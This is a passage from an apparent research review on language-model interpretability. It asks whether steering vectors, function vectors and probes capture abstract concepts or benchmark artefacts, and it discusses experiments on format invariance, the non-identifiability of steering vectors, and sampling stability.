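Experiments showed that a probe can learn an artefact of its dataset instead of the intended concept. Farquhar and colleagues trained probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and several unsupervised methods did this well. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, the same as chance. Two simpler methods now separated the prompts by the added word, and contrast-consistent search did so perfectly from many of its random starting points.

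Both copies of a question contain the same random word, so one might expect subtraction to cancel it. But subtraction cancels only what a feature adds equally to both copies. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that a shared feature can also alter the difference between them. In a simple model, the difference for question i, once the average difference has been removed, is

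dᵢ = sᵢt + wᵢu

Here sᵢ is 1 if the positive answer is correct and −1 if it isn't, and wᵢ is 1 for Banana and −1 for Shed. The vectors t and u represent the effects of truth and of the random word. A method without labels picks the direction in which the differences vary most, which is the random word's direction if u is longer than t.

A difference of means uses the labels. It reverses the sign of dᵢ whenever the positive answer is wrong, so the average is

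v = t + (average of sᵢwᵢ) u

When the words are random, sᵢwᵢ averages to about zero and the vector is close to t, however prominent the words are. A prominent feature therefore distorts a difference of means only if it is correlated with the concept in the benchmark, so the 2023 result does not apply directly to steering vectors computed this way. Farquhar and colleagues found that probes trained with labels worked well in all their experiments, and the sentiment of the reviews was still visible in the activations. The risk is greater for Zou and colleagues' principal-component method, because it can work without labels.

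The problem persists in newer models. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested probes and prompting methods, but not steering, on Llama 3.1 8B. In one of their datasets, political statements vary in both truth and left-right leaning, with no correlation between the two. Most methods sorted the statements by leaning even when the model was asked about truth. In real collections of political statements, truth and leaning may well be correlated, and a difference of means between statements labelled true and false would then also include political leaning.

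### What the view predicts

If a vector mostly encodes benchmark artefacts, it should work wherever the same artefact accompanies the desired answer and fail or reverse where it doesn't. Some transfer tests are much better than others at distinguishing such a vector from one that encodes the concept.

| Test | Prediction if artefacts dominate | Would a concept-level vector do the same? |
|---|---|---|
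| Fresh sample from the same benchmark | Nearly the same vector, once the sample is large | Yes |
| New instructions, same questions and answer format | Steering mostly survives | Yes |
| Different benchmark for the same concept | Steering works only if the benchmarks share artefacts, and may reverse | No, it should usually work |
| Truth or deception data of a different kind | Probes fall to chance, or below it if the artefact reverses | No, they should stay well above chance |
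| Translation of the same benchmark | Steering mostly survives, because answer format and relative length do | Yes |
| Examples written independently in another language | Steering is weak | No, it should usually work |

Tan and colleagues found that vectors transferred reasonably well to prompts with new instructions. This could happen whether the vectors captured the concept or an artefact of the benchmark, because the A/B format stayed the same. Tests on translated prompts have the same weakness. If the sycophantic answers in an English benchmark are longer, their Hindi translations will probably be longer too.

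If a steering vector records its benchmark, a sycophancy vector should also steer behaviour on an unrelated benchmark, such as one about an interest in music, when the two benchmarks share an artefact. A vector that represents the concept of sycophancy should have little effect there.

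## The case that models encode the concept and the format separately

The residual stream at any layer is a running sum, so a difference of means computed there is also a sum:

v = Δ(initial token vector) + Σ Δ(attention heads) + Σ Δ(perceptrons)

Each Δ is the difference of means for one component's output, and the sums cover every component up to that layer. A large model has thousands of attention heads. If a few of them respond to the concept the same way in every format, while many others respond to the format, the vector contains a concept part and a format part, and the format part may be far larger.

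On this view, the usual vector does mix concept and format, as critics say, but the model still has an abstract representation of the concept. The researcher may have combined that representation with too many other things when computing the vector.

### Function vectors

The main evidence comes from research on in-context learning, where a model infers a task from a few solved examples. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", it should answer "dirty". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that a small number of attention heads carry information about the task. Todd, Li and colleagues averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, then added the averages together to get a function vector. Unlike a difference of means, this uses no negative examples and no subtraction.

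Function vectors seemed at first to work in almost any context, but the early tests did not include a format change as large as the one from open questions to multiple choice. Over six tasks, adding the vectors to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J raised its accuracy without any solved examples from 5.5% to 57.5%. With 20 other prompt templates, accuracy averaged 40.0%, against 6.2% without the vectors. In ordinary sentences containing the words 'The word "x", means', the antonym vector raised the rate at which the model produced the opposite of x from 1.5% to 55.2%. (These tests used only words that the model got right when it had ten examples.) The templates differed only in the labels and punctuation around the word pairs, and the answer was always a word.

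In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) presented seven relations between words in three formats each. The relations were antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. The formats were open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English with four lettered options. This gave 21 datasets of 50 prompts each. The open-ended prompts contained five solved examples and the multiple-choice prompts three. The team tested four models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

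### Two ways of choosing attention heads

Activation patching looks for heads that change the output. The researchers first run the model on clean prompts and record each head's average output at the last token. Then they run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", where the examples no longer show a consistent relation. They replace one head's output with its average from the clean prompts and measure how much more probable the right answer, "dirty", becomes:

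CIE(a) = P(y | corrupted prompt, with a replaced by ā) − P(y | corrupted prompt)

Here a is the head's output, ā is its clean average, y is the right answer and CIE stands for causal indirect effect. If the probability of "dirty" rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the CIE is 0.15. A head's final score is the average of these effects, first over the prompts in each dataset and then over the datasets.

Representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience, looks for heads whose activity groups prompts by concept. For each head, the researchers compute the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts:

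Sᵢⱼ = cos(a(pᵢ), a(pⱼ))

They compare these values with a second table, in which Dᵢⱼ is 1 if prompts i and j illustrate the same concept, whatever their formats, and 0 otherwise. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two tables:

score(a) = ρ(S, D)

Four prompts, one for each combination of two concepts and two formats, form six pairs. A head that responds only to the concept gives similar outputs for the two pairs that share a concept and dissimilar outputs for the other four, so it scores 1. A head that responds only to the format gives similar outputs for the two pairs that share a format, neither of which shares a concept, and it scores −0.5.

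Patching gives a head a high score for restoring the right answer, even if the head's output contains a lot of information about the format. Similarity analysis does not take the model's answer into account, so a head can score well even if no later part of the model uses its output.

Opiełka and colleagues built two vectors for each concept and format by summing the average outputs of the K best heads on each measure. They call the vector from the patching heads a function vector, following Todd and colleagues, and the vector from the similarity heads a concept vector.

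### Different heads and nearly orthogonal vectors

The two methods chose mostly different heads. Their top five heads had none in common in any of the four models, and their top 20 shared at most four. In the larger Llama model, which has 5,120 heads, their top 100 shared six, whereas two random sets of that size would share about two, so the two sets are not entirely unrelated. They also lie at similar depths in the model.

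Function vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In the larger Llama model, function vectors from prompts with the same question type had an average cosine of 0.90, so the format largely determined their direction. Concept vectors mostly grouped by concept, but the format still affected them, since those from the same question type had an average cosine of 0.55. Function vectors still grouped by format when Opiełka and colleagues had the model answer multiple-choice questions with the word itself instead of a letter, so the answer letters do not explain the grouping.

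It would be easy to conclude that function vectors from different formats have nothing in common, but that does not follow. Suppose that each one is the sum of a format part F and a concept part C, all at right angles to one another, with the same lengths throughout. Then

cosine for the same format and different concepts = |F|² / (|F|² + |C|²)

cosine for the same concept and different formats = |C|² / (|F|² + |C|²)

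The two cosines add up to 1. If the first is 0.90, the second is 0.10, so the second pair of vectors looks nearly orthogonal even though both contain the same concept part, which is a third as long as the format part.

A difference of means would work better in this case, because subtracting the synonym vector from the antonym vector within one format cancels the format component F and leaves the same vector in every format. The near-orthogonality of function vectors is therefore weak evidence about steering vectors, which involve a subtraction. It would matter more if the model had one direction for "antonym in a multiple-choice question" and a different one for "antonym in an open-ended question", because subtraction would still leave two different vectors.

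Opiełka and colleagues favour this second explanation. They isolated three heads in the larger Llama model that ranked among the top ten for every format. These heads grouped the multiple-choice prompts by concept, but their outputs for one concept were nearly orthogonal across question types. The team argues that cosine similarity would have revealed a shared linear concept, but the calculation above shows that a small one could be easy to overlook with this measure.

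Another of their experiments suggests that function-vector heads carry some information that works across formats. They took the heads' average outputs on multiple-choice prompts and patched them into corrupted open-ended English prompts. The most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23, but the largest gain from patching open-ended outputs into multiple-choice prompts was only 0.02. None of the top five heads in any of these cross-format tests was among the top five concept-vector heads.

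### The "salty" example

The steering test uses an ambiguous prompt containing three examples of one relation, such as English antonyms, and two of English-to-French translation, followed by a new word. The unsteered model usually translates the word. Adding a function vector or a concept vector at the last token is meant to make the model follow the first relation instead.

In one case the new word is "salty". Before steering, the larger Llama model gives 49% probability to "sa", the first piece of the French *salé*, and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gain the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers add an antonym vector.

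| Vector | Computed from English prompts | Computed from French prompts | Computed from multiple-choice prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | opening bracket +53, "A" +1 |
| Concept vector | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The pieces "su" and "dou" probably begin *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts still seems to promote antonyms, but in French. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly promotes the bracket that comes before an answer letter, and it would fail completely in an evaluation that counted only "sweet". The concept vector promotes "sweet" in all three cases, though more weakly when it comes from multiple-choice prompts.

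Results for the other relations were less consistent. Function vectors usually had a larger effect than concept vectors when they came from open-ended English prompts, the format of the ambiguous task. Their effect often shrank when they came from other formats, especially multiple choice. The smaller effects of concept vectors more often persisted across formats. In the two larger models, function vectors from French prompts also made the French translation much more probable, and those from Spanish prompts raised its probability almost as much. These vectors seem to contain a general signal for "foreign language" rather than anything specific to French.

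Opiełka and colleagues also measured how similar the model's predictions were after steering with vectors from different formats. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

where p and q are the probabilities of each next token x under the two vectors. It is zero when the predictions are identical. Concept vectors gave lower values than function vectors in all four models, but this is partly what one would expect from vectors with weaker effects. Two vectors that did nothing at all would give a divergence of zero. The "salty" example is more informative in this respect, because the English concept vector's effect (+49) is close to the English function vector's (+56).

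A further test mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translation. Concept vectors computed from English prompts made the model more likely to give the Spanish antonym, such as *muerto* (dead) for *vivo* (alive), rather than an English word. The model apparently took the relation from the vector and the language from the prompt. This is the best evidence that a concept vector represents "antonym" rather than "English antonym", although the effects were smaller than in the original test.

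### Heads chosen for the property they display

A head gets a high similarity score if it responds similarly to the same concept in these three formats. The five highest-scoring heads out of 5,120 will therefore tend to look consistent across those formats, and their consistency there is only weak evidence that they would remain consistent in a fourth.

The steering tests are more independent, since they use new prompts and measure the model's output, but their vectors come from the same three formats. The researchers also chose the steering strength and number of heads that gave the largest average effect across all formats on antonym prompts, the relation in the "salty" example. So although the French and multiple-choice vectors come from formats different from that of the ambiguous prompt, those formats influenced the choice of heads and settings. Function vectors had a similar advantage,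 because patching also covered all three formats. A stricter test would choose the heads using only open-ended prompts and then compute the vector from multiple-choice ones.

Earlier work by the same team gives a reason for caution. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) computed concept vectors for the two Llama models, using fewer relations to choose the heads. Those vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The antonym vector from French prompts steered about as well as the one from English prompts, but the one from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect. The 2026 vectors transfer better, so the result seems to depend on how researchers select the heads and set up the test.

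The 2025 paper also found that some concepts may have no such vector. It looked for heads that represent "previous" and "next" in the same way across ordered lists, such as weekdays, and sequences of arbitrary words or letters. No head scored above 0.16, while the highest score for relations between words was 0.75. The larger model still answered 98% of the list questions and 62% of the sequence questions correctly. A model can therefore do well on a task even when this method finds no format-independent representation of the concept, though the method would miss a non-linear one.

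### Does the model use the invariant representation?

Concept vectors do little unless the prompt already suggests the concept. In the 2025 paper by Opiełka and colleagues, when the prompt contained no solved examples, function vectors got the larger Llama model to do the desired task 58% of the time, compared with 2% for concept vectors. The model also sometimes formed the right concept vector and then gave a wrong answer. Concept-vector heads could detect the relation while function-vector heads carry it out, or concept-vector heads could be a backup that the model rarely needs.

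*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against complete redundancy. The researchers had 17 models complete abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. They ranked the models' heads by similar concept and patching scores and set the outputs of more and more heads to zero. Removing the heads with the highest concept scores reduced accuracy by up to 20.7 percentage points more than removing random heads did, compared with up to 42.6 points for the heads with the highest patching scores.

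These results need not conflict with the earlier ones, because patching and removal test different things. Patching tests whether one head can restore a task that the prompt no longer shows, while removal tests whether the model can still perform a task without a group of heads when the prompt does show it. Concept-vector heads may contribute only when the prompt shows the task, which would also explain why they steer ambiguous prompts but not empty ones. However, the loss peaked only after the researchers had removed about a fifth of all heads, and a group that large may include some function-vector heads. The random groups also didn't match the concept-vector group's distribution across layers. Pinier and colleagues caution that a high concept score does not prove that a head is format-invariant or that the model uses it.

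The separation between heads that affect behaviour and heads that are invariant may also depend on how researchers look for them. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared function vectors from solved examples with those from written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city". The two sets of 20 most effective heads had only seven in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. They say they can't rule out a common representation that their method missed.

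Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* and did find attention heads shared between instructions and solved examples. They translated each head's output into the words it most promotes. Some heads promoted words describing the task instead of the answer, such as "cities" for questions about capital cities and "opposite" for antonyms. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, an average of 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and for solved examples.

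These heads also affected the model's answers. Yang and colleagues recorded the heads' average outputs on one style of prompt and inserted them into a prompt that named only a country, with no task. The model then gave the capital more often, and outputs from either style worked about equally well. Outputs from a related task, naming the country's currency, did not have the same effect. Across 17 tasks, the heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance. So a representation can be shared by two styles of prompt and also affect the answer. However, the criterion for choosing the heads was lenient, since a head qualified if one of its top ten words matched in just 10% of the prompts. Similarity between instructions and examples also doesn't guarantee similarity between open-ended and multiple-choice questions.

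### From word relations to honesty

Antonym and plural are tasks with short answers that researchers can check, and every prompt in the experiments above has one relation that the model must identify before it can answer. Honesty and sycophancy are ways of answering, so the same question can receive an honest or a dishonest reply. Finding format-invariant heads for honesty would require matched honest and dishonest replies in several formats, with the design table marking which replies share the trait. The heads that identify word relations may play no role in whether a reply is honest.

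Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* provides some evidence on a wider range of concepts, though it doesn't involve choosing heads. Shukla computed steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, and broke them down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features. If a vector represents its concept, the feature for that concept should be among the largest terms. It was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which was not significantly better than chance. We would expect this result if the usual methods miss the model's own representation, but also if the autoencoder split the concept across several features or didn't learn it.

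If models also encode traits separately from format, two sycophancy vectors from different formats could have low cosine similarity overall even though the components from certain attention heads point the same way. Steering with only those components should then work in both formats and in a third that was not used to choose the heads. Failure in the third format would suggest that the chosen heads suit only the first two. A similar question arises for truth, since researchers have reported both general truth directions and directions specific to one domain.

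## The case that behaviour alone cannot identify the vector

If two vectors point in different directions but make a model equally polite, a politeness test gives them the same score, so it can't show which of them, if either, is the model's own direction for politeness. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that every steering vector has infinitely many such equivalents. If they are right, the problem affects even a vector computed from a perfectly built dataset.

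### The null-space argument

A quantity is identifiable if the available observations fix it uniquely. For steering, let F be the part of the model that turns the activation h(x) at the steered layer, for a prompt x, into output logits. Two vectors v and v′ are observationally equivalent if

F(h(x) + λv) = F(h(x) + λv′) for every prompt x and every strength λ

A vector is identifiable if it has no equivalents apart from rescaled copies of itself, which only need a different strength.

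The proof relies on a linear approximation. Let J be the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the rate at which each logit changes as each coordinate of the activation changes. Then, for a small λ:

1. Steering with v gives F(h + λv) ≈ F(h) + λJv.
2. Suppose that some non-zero vector v₀ has no first-order effect on any logit, so that Jv₀ = 0.
3. For any number β, J(v + βv₀) = Jv + βJv₀ = Jv.
4. Steering with v + βv₀ therefore gives F(h) + λJv, the same as steering with v.

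Since β can be any number, infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v. The vectors that J sends to zero form its null space, whose dimension is the number of coordinates minus the rank of J.

Venkatesh and Kurapath illustrate this with a three-dimensional example in which the output depends only on the first two coordinates. The vectors (2, 1, 3) and (2, 1, −3) have the same effect, yet their cosine similarity is −0.29. So a low or even negative cosine similarity between two sycophancy vectors does not prove that they have different effects.

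### How much of a vector is invisible?

The algebra is correct, but J varies with the prompt. For v and v + v₀ to be equivalent in general, v₀ must be in the null space for every prompt, and each new prompt can rule out some candidates. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that more data cannot help. If the observed logits contain noise with variance σ², the information that n prompts provide about v along a direction u is

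(1/σ²) Σ |J(xᵢ)u|²

This is zero if every J(xᵢ) sends u to zero, however large n is, and positive if even one does not. The reply therefore holds only if all prompts share a null space, which is the point in dispute.

It is also unclear whether J has much of a null space, even for one prompt. With the paper's own typical figures of about 50,000 possible tokens and 4,000 activation coordinates, a change in any direction could in principle alter the outputs. The final normalisation step does create one nearly exact null direction, because rescaling the last activation barely changes the result, but that direction depends on the activation and so differs from prompt to prompt.

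Venkatesh and Kurapath rely instead on effective rank, which leaves out directions whose effect on the output is very weak compared with the strongest one. A long enough vector can still make a weak, nonzero effect matter. The two authors put the rank at 57 out of 4,096 for their Llama model and 139 out of 2,048 for their Qwen model, but they calculated these figures from the covariance of activations over 200 prompts, which shows the directions in which activations vary naturally. They didn't use J, which shows the directions to which the output responds. With one activation per prompt, the covariance matrix from 200 prompts also can't have a rank above 199, whatever the model.

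Even when a null space exists, behaviour determines part of the vector. Any vector v is the sum of a part inside the null space and a part perpendicular to it, and all vectors equivalent to v share the perpendicular part, which is (2, 1, 0) in the three-coordinate example. A researcher who knew the null space could remove the part inside it from two vectors and compare what remained.

Venkatesh and Kurapath consider researchers who can see the activations at one layer, but their definition of equivalence compares only outputs. A difference of means is computed directly from activations, so a given dataset and position determine it completely, including any part that has no effect on the output. The argument therefore limits what we can infer from steering results but leaves open what we might learn from the activations.

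A second argument in the paper is that a model can store its activations in different coordinates without behaving differently. If we multiply every activation by an invertible matrix A and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, the steering vector v becomes Av. Because the weights have changed, this is only weak evidence about which vector represents a concept in a fixed model, but the change of coordinates can alter cosine similarity. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but tripling the first coordinate gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8. In real models, the normalisation in each layer rules out most such changes other than rotations, which leave cosines unchanged.

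### Adding random vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their prediction on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a steering vector v as the difference of means from 50 contrast pairs. One formality pair contrasts a request for a professional email with a request to text a friend. They then added a random vector orthogonal to v and compared the text each model wrote when steered with v to the text it wrote when steered with the sum.

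Cohen's d is the gap between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation. With ten random vectors, d averaged 0.119 in one model and 0.131 in the other. Researchers usually treat values below 0.2 as negligible.

But this result does not require a null space. The sum still contains all of v, and in 4,096 dimensions the random vector's typical cosine with the direction that most increases politeness is only about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Adding a random vector as long as v should therefore hardly change the politeness score, even if v were the model's only direction for politeness.

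The paper's own explanation for the experiment comes close to this. It compares the effect of v to a steady wind and that of the random vector to turbulence. On this account, the random vector changes many logits without consistently favouring the trait, so it isn't in the null space. In the logit tests, a vector orthogonal to v and of the same length moved the logits 54% to 105% as much as v did, whereas a null vector should hardly move them.

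A version of the paper that tests formality, politeness and humour also reports the ratio

R = |logits(v) − logits(v + v⊥)| / |logits(v) − logits(random vector)|

where v⊥ is at right angles to v and all three vectors have the same length. R ranges from 0.49 to 0.90 over the six combinations of model and trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath take values below 1 as support for equivalence. However, the vectors compared in the numerator differ by v⊥, which has length |v|, while those in the denominator differ by about √2|v|. If the model responded equally to every direction, R would be 1/√2, or 0.71. The six values average 0.70.

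In that version, the researchers also steered with the random vector alone, without v, and measured its effect as a percentage of v's. With ten random vectors per trait, the averages ranged from 96% to 101%. Under the null-space argument, the effect should be near zero, since a null vector should do nothing on its own. If an arbitrary vector scores as well as the formality vector, the most likely explanation is that the test did not detect the formality vector's effect.

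The scoring method makes this plausible. It relies on features such as sentence length and the use of formal and informal words, and Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute some odd results to scores near the top of the scale. They describe a difference of 0.022 as less than 2.5% of the formality score, which suggests scores of around 0.9 out of 1. If the unsteered model already scores close to the maximum, any two vectors that don't damage the text will look equivalent.

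The equivalence was also weaker across different kinds of prompt. In 24 combinations of model, trait and prompt setting, d ranged from 0.21 to 0.63. Every value exceeds the 0.2 cut-off the researchers had set for a negligible difference, and seven exceed 0.5. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the equivalence holds.

### Two ways of computing the vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared difference-of-means vectors with vectors based on the first principal component of the same data. The cosine between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but d stayed below 0.27. This is a better test than adding random vectors, because the second vector does not contain the first. Taken at face value, the result shows that two standard methods produce very different vectors that steer equally well.

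Two equally long vectors with a cosine of −0.54 could be truly equivalent only if most of each vector had no effect on the output. Their difference would lie in the null space, so the part that affects the output could make up at most (1 − 0.54)/2, or 23%, of each vector's squared length. This is possible if most directions are null, but the logit tests suggest otherwise.

The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so a researcher has to choose the direction that increases the trait. Reversing the vector would change the cosine from −0.54 to +0.54. Venkatesh and Kurapath give no rule for this choice. If they used the wrong direction, the two vectors should have pushed the trait in opposite directions, and a small d would suggest that neither had much effect. A table comparing steered and unsteered scores would settle this, but the paper has none.

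The principal component may also miss the concept altogether, because software often subtracts the average from the data before finding the component. If the data are differences between positive and negative activations, their average is the difference of means, so this step removes the vector that the other method keeps. bamdad's blog post *Two bugs in repeng* describes a case in a steering library where the resulting component reflected only variation among the negative examples. It is unknown whether this happened in Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiment, but it could produce low cosines without any null space.

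### Different vectors that do work

Vectors that visibly change behaviour provide better evidence for the many-vectors view. A 2024 forum post, *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, reports more than 800 vectors, all at right angles to one another, that made a language model write code. It builds on a method that searches for vectors by optimisation, without contrast pairs.

These vectors might still share a small component along a single "write code" direction. Because they are at right angles to one another, their squared cosines with any direction add up to at most 1. With 800 vectors, the average is at most 1/800, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.035. A component that small could steer a model if the vectors were very long. Alternatively, later layers may turn many different directions into the same one. Either way, someone who found one of the 800 would be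 wrong to call it the model's direction for writing code.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with trained vectors in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They assigned a random six-letter name to a numerical function, such as division by four, and trained Gemma 3 12B to predict the function's outputs, adjusting only a vector added at the tokens of that name. The model could then describe the function in words and in code, although the training examples had contained only inputs and outputs.

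Training with five random seeds produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. They were also very different from the obvious candidate, the average activation on the function's real name minus that on the invented name. That simpler vector also worked well at early layers. The test went beyond the training format, so memorised answers can't explain the trained vectors' success.

The null-space argument offers a possible explanation. Each training step changes v by −ηJᵀg, where η is the step size and g is the direction in which the logits would increase the error. For a null direction u, the change along u is

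u · (−ηJᵀg) = −η(Ju) · g = 0

Training does not change the parts of a vector that have no effect on the logits, so runs that start from different random vectors will still differ in those parts when training ends. The runs could also differ in parts that do affect the logits, since different logits can still produce good answers. The low cosine similarities between the trained vectors are consistent with either explanation.

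Wang and colleagues suggest that training finds a representation the model already has and pushes activations towards it. Their results on risk-taking give this some support. They trained a small add-on to the model's weights to make cautious choices, and it behaved much like a constant steering vector. The tokens closest to that vector included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages, even though no option was labelled as safe in training. A vector may therefore be related to the intended concept even if it is only one of many possible solutions.

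### Alignment with the output

The equation F(h + λv) ≈ F(h) + λJv suggests that a vector's success depends on Jv, the part that reaches the output. Billa (2026) tested a related idea in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, using the logit lens. This technique applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer to see which token the model would produce if it stopped there. For each concept and layer, Billa measured how often the correct token ranked first.

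The best score across layers strongly predicted how well a difference of means could steer a concept. Over 24 two-answer concept families, the rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in each of five models. For example, when a prompt asked for a continent, the best score was about 0.70, and steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised the target answer's probability by 0.77.

Linear probe accuracy did not predict steering success in the same way. In Gemma-2-2B, a probe identified the answer with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect.

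Part of the correlation comes from concepts that score zero and cannot be steered. Without the low-scoring concepts, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed above 0.8 in three others. One exception was gender, which scored 0.50 even though steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa notes that the probability was already about 0.4, but it could still have risen much further.

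All the main tests had one-token answers, and the logit lens mostly scored zero until the last quarter of the layers. Panickssery and colleagues' vectors for broader behaviours worked best at layer 13 of 32. Later layers can evidently transform a vector into something that affects the output, but the logit lens skips those layers.

A vector can steer a model because it aligns with the output, whether or not it represents a concept. Billa used a vector to redirect prompts about London towards "Paris", and the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". This may show only that the vector promotes the word "Paris". Yuan and Vlachos' vector for logical reasoning promoted the label "contradiction" in much the same way. Any vector that promotes the right token will score well on a benchmark that counts answer tokens.

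### What a successful test leaves open

Suppose the score on benchmark A rises equally with sycophancy and answer length, the two coordinates used earlier, while the score on benchmark B rises with sycophancy and falls with length. A vector (s, l) then changes the score by s + l on A and s − l on B.

| Vector | What it contains | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | only sycophancy | 2 | 2 |
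| (0, 2) | only length | 2 | −2 |
| (1, 1) | both | 2 | 0 |

A researcher who tests only on A cannot tell these vectors apart, because the pure sycophancy vector gets the same score as the others. Successful steering on A therefore doesn't show whether a vector represents sycophancy or is an artefact.

The difference between the first two vectors, (2, −2), has no effect on A and an effect of 4 on B, so testing on prompts from both benchmarks tells the two vectors apart.

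## Does a fresh sample from the same benchmark give the same vector?

We can learn little from comparing vectors from two benchmarks unless we know how much two vectors from the same benchmark differ. If two samples of questions from one sycophancy benchmark gave vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.5, a similarity of 0.5 between vectors from two such benchmarks would be no evidence that either contained an artefact.

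To measure this by resampling, researchers can compare the vector from a random subset of the contrast pairs with one from a larger set that includes the subset, as in the FLORES check, or with one from a set that shares no pairs with it.

### How many contrast pairs are enough?

Braun ran the test on 36 datasets from Model-Written Evaluations, using layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. The reference vector for each dataset came from 500 pairs. Braun then drew subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times for each size, and averaged the cosines between the subset vectors and the reference vector. For most datasets, the average exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

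Steering performance levels off at about the same point. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) reports little improvement beyond roughly 100 to 160 examples in Llama 3 8B and 70B. *CircuitSteer* (2026) resampled examples from fixed pools for Gemma-2-2B and obtained average cosines of 0.90 for a toxicity vector and 0.97 for a sycophancy vector, although it builds its vectors from sparse autoencoder features.

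Braun's subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which inflates the agreement. A rough calculation shows by how much. Let s be the vector that an unlimited sample from the benchmark would give, and let t be the average squared distance between a single pair's difference and s, divided by |s|². If the noise spreads over many dimensions, then

cosine between two disjoint samples of n pairs ≈ 1 / (1 + t/n)

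cosine between n pairs and a reference of N pairs that includes them ≈ √[(1 + t/N) / (1 + t/n)]

A dataset that just reaches 0.90 with 100 of the 500 pairs has a t of about 31. The table lists the other implications.

| Pairs in the sample | Cosine with the 500-pair reference | Cosine with a disjoint sample of the same size | Cosine with an unlimited sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
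| 100 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 250 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

For this dataset, vectors computed from two separate samples of 100 pairs would have a cosine of only 0.76. At 500 pairs, the overlapping test would compare the reference vector with itself, so it would show perfect agreement whatever the data.

Most of Braun's datasets did better than this one. Even here, a vector computed from 250 pairs, the number Braun used for steering, has a cosine of 0.94 with the vector an unlimited sample would give. Yet steering moved the model away from the target behaviour on about a third of all test questions, and sampling noise this small is unlikely to explain so many failures.

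### The same questions under different prompts

Changing the prompt has a much larger effect than changing the sample. Braun and colleagues computed vectors from the same questions with seven types of prompt, one for each combination of three elements. The elements are the answer token at the end (as in Panickssery and colleagues' method), an instruction at the start that encourages or discourages the behaviour, and five solved examples that show the behaviour or its opposite.

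Vectors from different prompt types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. The researchers report that vectors from the same prompt type had a cosine above 0.99 when computed from 200 to 500 examples. That cosine is higher than the calculation above implies for the noisier datasets, perhaps because the samples overlapped. But even if vectors from the same prompt type had a cosine of only 0.89, sampling noise would not explain most of the difference between prompt types.

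Part of the difference comes from the position at which the researchers record the activation. As Braun points out, a model that has just read an answer is about to produce whatever follows it, such as a closing bracket, while a model that has read only the question is about to produce the answer. The lowest cosine is 0.07 across all the prompts, but 0.25 among those that end with the answer and 0.32 among those that don't.

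Despite these differences, the seven types steered about equally well on average. They also tended to succeed on the same datasets, with many correlations above 0.8. Correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and the vector from five solved examples correlated negatively with many of the others. Matching average scores therefore don't show that different vectors produce the same behaviour, since the vectors may work on different questions.

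The results for different prompt types also show that a vector can stabilise quickly for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. When the prompts had an instruction and no answer token, a vector computed from ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the full vector in most datasets. The standard prompt needed about 150 pairs. Braun attributes this to closer agreement among the differences from individual pairs, but some of that agreement may come from repetition. Braun wrote the instructions for each dataset, not for each question, so nearly the same words distinguish the positive prompt from the negative one in every pair. Any effect of those words unrelated to the behaviour would recur in every difference and make the vector look stable. The vectors from prompts with an instruction and no answer token steered no better than the others.

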